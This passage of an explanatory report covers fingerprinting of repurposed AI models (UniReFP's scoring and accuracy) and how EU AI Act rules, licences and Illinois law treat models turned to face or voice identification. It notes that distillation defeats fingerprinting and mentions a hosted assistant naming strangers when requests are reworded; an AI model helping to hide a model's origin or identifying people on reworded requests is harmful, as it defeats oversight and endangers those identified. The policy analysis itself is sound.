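$$S = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{2}{M(M-1)} \sum_{u<v} \left(1 - \frac{\text{JSD}(s_{iu}, s_{iv})}{\ln 2}\right)$$

There are $N$ groups of $M$ pictures, and $s_{iu}$ is the list for picture $u$ in group $i$, with equal weight on each category present. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how different two lists are. Identical lists get a similarity of 1, "dog, bus" and "dog, car" get 0.5, and lists with nothing in common get 0. The score is the average similarity over all pairs within each group and then over all groups.

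A descendant should assign similar categories to ten pictures that look quite different to a person, which gives a high score. An unrelated model should mostly classify the pictures by what they show, so its categories should vary more. UniReFP classifies the suspect model as a descendant if the score is at least 0.5.

### How well UniReFP works

Geng and colleagues tested classification, object detection and segmentation, repurposing models from each task for the other two. They used three image datasets, one of pets and two of everyday scenes. For each combination, they compared 50 repurposed models with 50 they had trained independently.

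The *area under the curve* (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen descendant scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated model. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The reported AUC was above 0.8 in all 18 combinations and at least 0.97 in 13. It was 1 on all three collections when a classifier had been turned into a segmentation model.

An AUC doesn't show what share of descendants the test detects at the 0.5 threshold, or what share of unrelated models it wrongly flags. The paper gives neither rate. Even if the test had flagged none of 50 unrelated models, its actual false-alarm rate could still be about 6%. A court would probably want a much better estimate.

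Extra changes made the models harder to recognise. In one test, the researchers deleted 70% of a segmentation model's backbone weights, turned the model into a classifier, deleted more weights and fine-tuned the result. The AUC fell to 0.735. *Distillation*, which trains a new model to copy the original's answers without using its weights, hides a model's origin even more effectively. When the original and the copy were both classifiers, the AUC was between 0.45 and 0.56, about the same as guessing.

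None of the tests involved face recognition, and UniReFP would probably fail on it because the method requires the old and new models to use the same categories, such as "dog" and "bus". Geng and colleagues do not expect it to work if someone turns a model trained on animals into one for vehicles. A face identifier returns names or embeddings, which have even less in common with the original categories.

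Comparing weights might work better for a repurposed face model, because most of the backbone would remain. Li and colleagues already leave out the head when they compare language models, but they did not test models with replaced heads. An investigator would also need to obtain the suspect model's weights first.

### The limits of tracing

A fingerprint shows where a model came from, but not how people use it. Even if a developer proved that a face search product uses its backbone, investigators would need other evidence, such as the gallery, customer records or search logs, to tell whether the product searches photographs of consenting employees or of protesters.

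Fingerprinting also requires at least being able to send pictures to the suspect model and see its answers. Outsiders can't do this when a police force or a stalker runs a face identifier on a private computer. European law can place duties on someone who modifies a model, but a regulator can't enforce those duties without knowing that the altered model exists.

Developers can't recall a downloaded model, even if they can trace it. A hosting site can remove a derivative, which makes it harder for new users to find, but existing copies keep working. The original developer can publish a safer version, but people who want the forbidden ability have no reason to install it.

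### Indirect signals

The AI safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese model developer Z.AI address this loss of visibility in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published in November 2026 (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). They suggest three indirect signals: misuse of similar hosted models, technical monitoring of derivatives on public sites, and shared systems for early warnings and incident response. They acknowledge that these signals do not fully restore that visibility.

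If many users try to identify strangers with a hosted model, some people are probably doing the same with downloaded models. But the people most careful to avoid detection may not use hosted models at all, so a month with few such attempts on a hosted service is only weak evidence that nobody is misusing downloaded models.

Staged release can give a developer some of this information before it publishes the weights. Z.AI first let selected security partners test GLM-5.3, then offered hosted access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. A developer can watch for misuse during the hosted stage, but someone planning surveillance could wait and download the weights.

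Besides reading the labels of public derivatives, a hosting site could run a standard face or voice comparison test on the popular ones and look for unusual improvements over their parent models. In Longpre and colleagues' data, 2,875 models accounted for about half of all downloads, so testing those would be manageable. But this would miss most specialised tools. The deepfake models averaged about 430 downloads, so few would be popular enough to be tested.

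A company that sees part of an operation using another company's model could help by sharing a warning. For example, OpenAI found references to Meta's Llama in the code of the Peer Review surveillance tool. Meta could not have learned this from its download counts, and a warning could prompt Meta or a hosting site to look for related public models.

Tse and colleagues also see hosting sites as the natural place to control access, for example by checking the identity of people who download certain models. Such checks would record who downloaded a model, but they would reduce privacy and cause some inconvenience to legitimate users. They would also have to cover derivatives, because anyone who passed the check could upload a copy elsewhere under a new name.

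## How European law treats a change of purpose

The law may place duties on whoever introduces a new use of a model, even when the developer can neither prevent nor see that use. The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), usually called the AI Act, is a detailed attempt at this. It bans a few practices, sets strict requirements for uses it classes as *high-risk*, and places separate duties on developers of general-purpose models.

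### Intended purpose

The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the official definition of intended purpose as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider". The *provider* is whoever develops a system, or has someone develop it, and releases it under its own name. Instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documents count as evidence of the purpose. A *deployer* is a person or organisation that uses the system professionally.

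The concept of intended purpose comes from product safety law and fits general-purpose systems badly, as CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* points out. An inspector can test a lift against its one purpose, but ChatGPT has no specific purpose. The Act partly avoids the problem by separating *models* from *systems*, the products that people build around them. It defines a general-purpose model by its wide range of abilities, but classifies a system as high-risk mainly by its purpose.

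Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026), only a system's intended purpose decides whether it falls under a listed high-risk use. A latent ability to identify people therefore doesn't make an image assistant high-risk if its provider offers it only for describing pictures. The AI Act also refers to "reasonably foreseeable misuse", but the duty to assess it applies to providers whose systems are already high-risk.

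### Face databases and live identification

Since February 2025 the Act has banned AI systems that build or expand face recognition databases by untargeted scraping of pictures from the internet or security cameras. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that the ban targets the steps that come before recognition. It would cover a company that scraped millions of profile pictures and stored their CLIP embeddings as a gallery, even though CLIP was not built for faces, but not a gallery of 200 employees who posed for their photographs. The ban mentions only facial images, so it does not cover a database of scraped voices.

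Another ban covers *real-time remote biometric identification*, which means identifying people from their bodies or behaviour, without their active involvement and with no significant delay. Police may not use it in publicly accessible spaces except to search for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. They also need a national law that allows it and, except in emergencies, prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority. According to Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses*, police can't use live face recognition to identify a shoplifter or to look for potential criminals at a busy festival.

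This ban covers only use for law enforcement. A company doesn't break it by selling the software, and a shop that scanned its customers' faces would instead have to follow the high-risk rules and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

### When biometrics are high-risk

Remote biometric identification that the Act doesn't ban is high-risk, whether it happens live or later. The European Commission's *Biometrics* page gives examples on both sides of the line:

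| Use | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Searching stadium camera footage for offenders after an incident | Yes | Visitors take no active part |
| Checking visitors at a stadium entrance against a list of banned people | No | Visitors step up to the camera |
| Matching recordings against a database of known speakers | Yes | Speakers take no active part |
| Finding public figures in a broadcaster's archive | Yes | They take no active part |
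| Unlocking a phone | No | This is verification |
| Comparing faces within the footage of one crime scene | No | The system doesn't establish anyone's identity |

The same face matcher could perform most of these tasks, so its classification depends on the setting. Treating the stadium entrance as an exception is questionable. If a camera there compares each of 50,000 visitors with 1,000 banned people, it makes 50 million comparisons. Even at a false match rate of one in a million, it would wrongly flag about 50 visitors, and stepping up to the camera does not protect them from that error.

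A company can't escape the high-risk category by dividing a product into harmless-looking parts. The draft guidelines treat linked components, including agents that work together, as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose. However, this rule would be hard to apply to someone who combines several companies' general-purpose models, as Lermen and colleagues did, because none of those companies intended the combination.

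It is also unclear how the rules apply to a model that names people from memory. The Act's definition of biometric identification involves comparing someone's data with a database, but GPT-4o needed no separate database to recognise Donald Trump's voice. The Commission accepts that a reference database can consist of transformed biometric data from the internet. A regulator could argue that a model's weights fit that description, but a developer could reply that the weights contain no separate record for each person.

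### Taking on the provider's duties

Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, anyone who changes the intended purpose of a released system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The rule explicitly includes general-purpose systems and requires no minimum amount of technical work. A police force that bought an ordinary image assistant and used it to identify suspects could therefore become a provider without changing the model's weights.

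The original provider is then no longer responsible for that particular system but has to help the new provider. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, specifies that this help includes sharing enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclosing known limitations and failures, and giving targeted access for testing. Providers that break this rule can now be fined, and for a large company the fine can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

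A provider can avoid the duty to help by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. This is reasonable for a company that doesn't want its system used for surveillance. But a buyer who ignores the restriction may never learn about a serious weakness, such as a much higher false match rate for one ethnic group, and the people the system wrongly identifies would be harmed.

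Private individuals mostly fall outside these rules, because the AI Act's duties for deployers don't apply to purely personal use. A stalker who matches faces at home might be breaking criminal law, but is unlikely to face a case under the Act.

### What the original developer owes

Under Article 53, a company that releases a general-purpose model has duties that apply regardless of how others later use it. The company must keep technical documentation for regulators and give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. Both sets of documents describe the model's intended tasks and acceptable-use policy. The company must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the model's training data.

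Developers of free and open-source models with public weights don't have to prepare the two sets of documents unless the model poses *systemic risk*, meaning large-scale harm linked to the most advanced abilities. The exemption applies only if the licence lets people use, change and share the model freely. A developer that forbids certain uses may therefore lose it, which slightly discourages developers from restricting use for surveillance.

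The Act presumes that a model has the high-impact abilities associated with systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires developers of these models to test them, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which many developers use to show compliance, names four risks that they must always assess: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Identification isn't on this list, but developers must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, and a model's ability to unmask anonymous writers on a large scale might count as one.

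Some of the models with the clearest latent abilities may not count as general-purpose. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) quotes an introductory passage of the Act under which models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general. The original versions of CLIP were smaller. The Commission adopted a different rough test in its July 2025 guidelines, under which a model should count if its training took more than $10^{23}$ operations and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video.

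CLIP and DINOv3 produce embeddings, so they would normally fail this test however much computing power was used to train them. The guidelines also give a model trained only to transcribe speech as an example of one too narrow to count, which would probably exclude Whisper, although both Whisper and CLIP can help to identify people.

### When a modifier becomes a model provider

The July 2025 guidelines also cover people who modify a general-purpose model. A modifier becomes the provider of a new model if

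$$C_{\text{modification}} > \frac{1}{3}\, C_{\text{original}}$$

where $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of $10^{25}$ for a model with systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ for any other. A modifier that crosses the threshold owes documentation only for its own changes, such as the new training data, unless the result is a model with systemic risk.

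The computing threshold spares small companies from documenting every minor adjustment, and computing is easier to measure than a change in ability. But the threshold is a poor test of whether a model has been repurposed, because training a few added parameters can greatly strengthen an ability, as it did with Kimi-Audio's recognition of voices.

This matters less when someone sells a finished identification product, because the high-risk rules apply no matter how little computing went into it. The gap is wider when someone fine-tunes a model to match faces and publishes only the new weights, because they may have used too little computing to become a model provider and may not have released a complete system.

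### An example with a police force

Suppose that in 2028 a firm downloads an open-weight model that describes pictures in words. The model took $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations to train, so it counts as general-purpose, and it has a standard open-source licence. The firm freezes the model's billion-parameter image backbone and trains a face-matching head on a million photographs. It sells the result to a police force for finding suspects in recorded footage.

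The firm would become the provider of a new general-purpose model if it used more than $10^{23}$ operations. Running a picture through the backbone takes about two operations per parameter for each of the 256 patches into which the model divides the picture. For a million pictures, that comes to

$$2 \times 10^{9} \times 256 \times 10^{6} \approx 5 \times 10^{17}$$

Training the small head adds little, and the total is about 0.0005% of the threshold. Even fine-tuning the whole backbone for 100 passes over the photographs would use about 0.15% of it.

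The firm is still the provider of a high-risk system, because it developed the system and sells it under its own name for remote identification. The main duties fall as follows:

| Who | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Original developer | Have a copyright policy; publish a summary of the training data |
| Firm | Manage risks; check data quality; test accuracy and security; write documentation and instructions; make human oversight possible; have the system assessed before sale; register it; monitor it and report serious incidents |
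| Police force | Follow the instructions; assign trained staff; keep logs; assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use; obtain authorisation for searches for suspects |

The police normally have to request this authorisation from a court or similar authority within 48 hours of starting a search. They don't need it for the first identification of a potential suspect based on objective facts directly linked to the crime. In general, two qualified people must also confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but a country can drop this requirement for its police if it considers it disproportionate.

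The original developer may also need a contract with the firm. Article 25 requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies a model for it. Open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose models. This requirement seems hard to apply to weights that thousands of people download anonymously, though a standard licence might be enough. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) observes that real supply chains are often more complex than the roles in the Act.

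If the firm instead advertised a tool for finding similar objects, and the police chose on their own to use it on faces, the police would take on the provider's duties. But if the firm's sales staff had told the police that the tool could find suspects, those statements would be evidence of the firm's intended purpose. If the firm had filled the gallery by scraping social media indiscriminately, it would have broken the ban on building face databases that way.

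### Authors and places

The biometric rules probably don't cover identifying the author of a text. The Act's definition of biometric data includes behavioural characteristics, and writing style is arguably one. But the Commission's examples suggest a narrower reading. They include the way a person types as biometric, while excluding a system that scans text for extreme content that may reveal political opinions.

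Working out where a photograph was taken is even further from the definition, because a street or hillside isn't a characteristic of a person. The Commission also excludes software that tracks a suspect between cameras by clothing colour and body outline without matching biometric features.

Other high-risk categories might still apply. One covers systems that police use to profile people during investigations, which could include linking pseudonymous accounts to a suspect. Another covers tools for monitoring workers' behaviour, which could include a product that identifies who wrote anonymous staff complaints. A private investigator's tool might fit neither category. The GDPR would still generally apply to how the investigator handles personal data, but it doesn't require anyone to test the tool's accuracy before selling it.

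### When the rules apply

The 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules by 16 months, partly because the technical standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) reports that only one of these standards had come out by October 2026. As of December 2026, the main dates are:

| Date | Rules |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on scraped face databases and most live identification by police |
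| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | New ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for biometrics, including Article 25 |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

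The bans on scraping and live identification therefore already apply, but the rule on changing a system's purpose doesn't yet apply to biometrics. If the firm in the example sold its system before December 2027, the system would have until August 2030 to comply, provided that nobody significantly changed its design. The firm could keep selling new copies of the unchanged product in the meantime. An older system for private customers has no final deadline unless its design changes, so the delay benefits companies that sell early and don't change their designs.

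### Licences and the Illinois law

A developer can also forbid uses in a model's licence. Henderson and colleagues give the example of OpenRAIL, a family of licences that let people download and change a model but prohibit uses such as defamation, disinformation and law enforcement. A licence can apply from the day of release, anywhere in the world, and can cover uses that the AI Act leaves out, such as naming anonymous authors.

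Licence restrictions are hard to enforce because the developer has to find the user, who may live in a country where the licence has little force, and pay for a legal case. The person whose face someone searched for is not a party to the licence and usually can't enforce it. Still, a clear restriction may discourage established companies, which have reputations and assets to lose.

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a private company to explain why in writing and get written consent before it collects someone's fingerprint, voiceprint or scan of face geometry. People can sue a company directly for $1,000 if it broke these rules negligently and $5,000 if it did so recklessly or intentionally, without proving any further harm. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case about suggesting names for faces in users' photographs. Since 2024, repeated collection from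 one person by the same method has counted as a single violation, which limits the largest claims.

This law applies according to what data a company collects, so it treats a repurposed general model the same as a dedicated face recogniser. But it excludes government agencies and contractors working for state or local government in Illinois, so it would do little to restrict the police system in the example. Its definition of biometric identifiers also expressly excludes writing samples. A developer that only publishes a model, without collecting anyone's face geometry, would probably have no obligations under the law when someone else uses the model to identify people.

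### Whether the original developer should be responsible

The strongest reason to hold the original developer responsible is that it can act before the model spreads. Tse and colleagues recommend more cautious safety thresholds for open releases than for hosted models, because an open release can't be undone. The developer also knows how it trained the model and can run one thorough test, which is cheaper than having hundreds of small firms each look for the same hidden ability. Victims may also find a well-known developer much easier to identify than an anonymous person who modified its model.

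But the person who builds a face search tool chooses its purpose, gallery and customers, and the developer of the underlying model may know none of these. The ability to recognise faces may also be almost unavoidable, since it appears even in networks trained only on images of objects. A strict rule could therefore make the developer of nearly any good image classifier responsible for face recognition. When better face recognisers are already free, penalising that developer would prevent very little harm.

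Making companies responsible for later misuse would also encourage them to keep their models closed. Henderson and colleagues describe an early dispute over a proposal for the AI Act that would have made developers of open-source models liable. Critics argued that this would stifle innovation and obstruct safety research, which often needs access to a model's weights. Large companies could bear the legal risk more easily than universities, so the burden might be greatest for the developers that allow the most outside scrutiny.

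These arguments are more convincing against making developers liable for every later use than against requiring them to test and disclose. Under such a duty, a developer could run worst-case tests of how well its model identifies people and publish the results. It would be responsible for failing to test or for hiding the results, while a firm that sold a surveillance product would be responsible for that product. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, distinguishes model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. Treating fine-tuners as a separate group would help divide responsibility, because someone who deliberately strengthens a model's ability to identify people knows more about the likely use than the original developer did.

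The new ban on sexual images shows how a law could go further. It covers systems made to produce such images, and also systems that lack reasonable safeguards and can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them "without requiring significant technical modification". A similar rule for identification would cover a hosted assistant that named strangers whenever a user reworded the request. Whether it covered an open-weight model would depend largely on whether a court considered adding one layer, trained in a few minutes, to be a significant modification.
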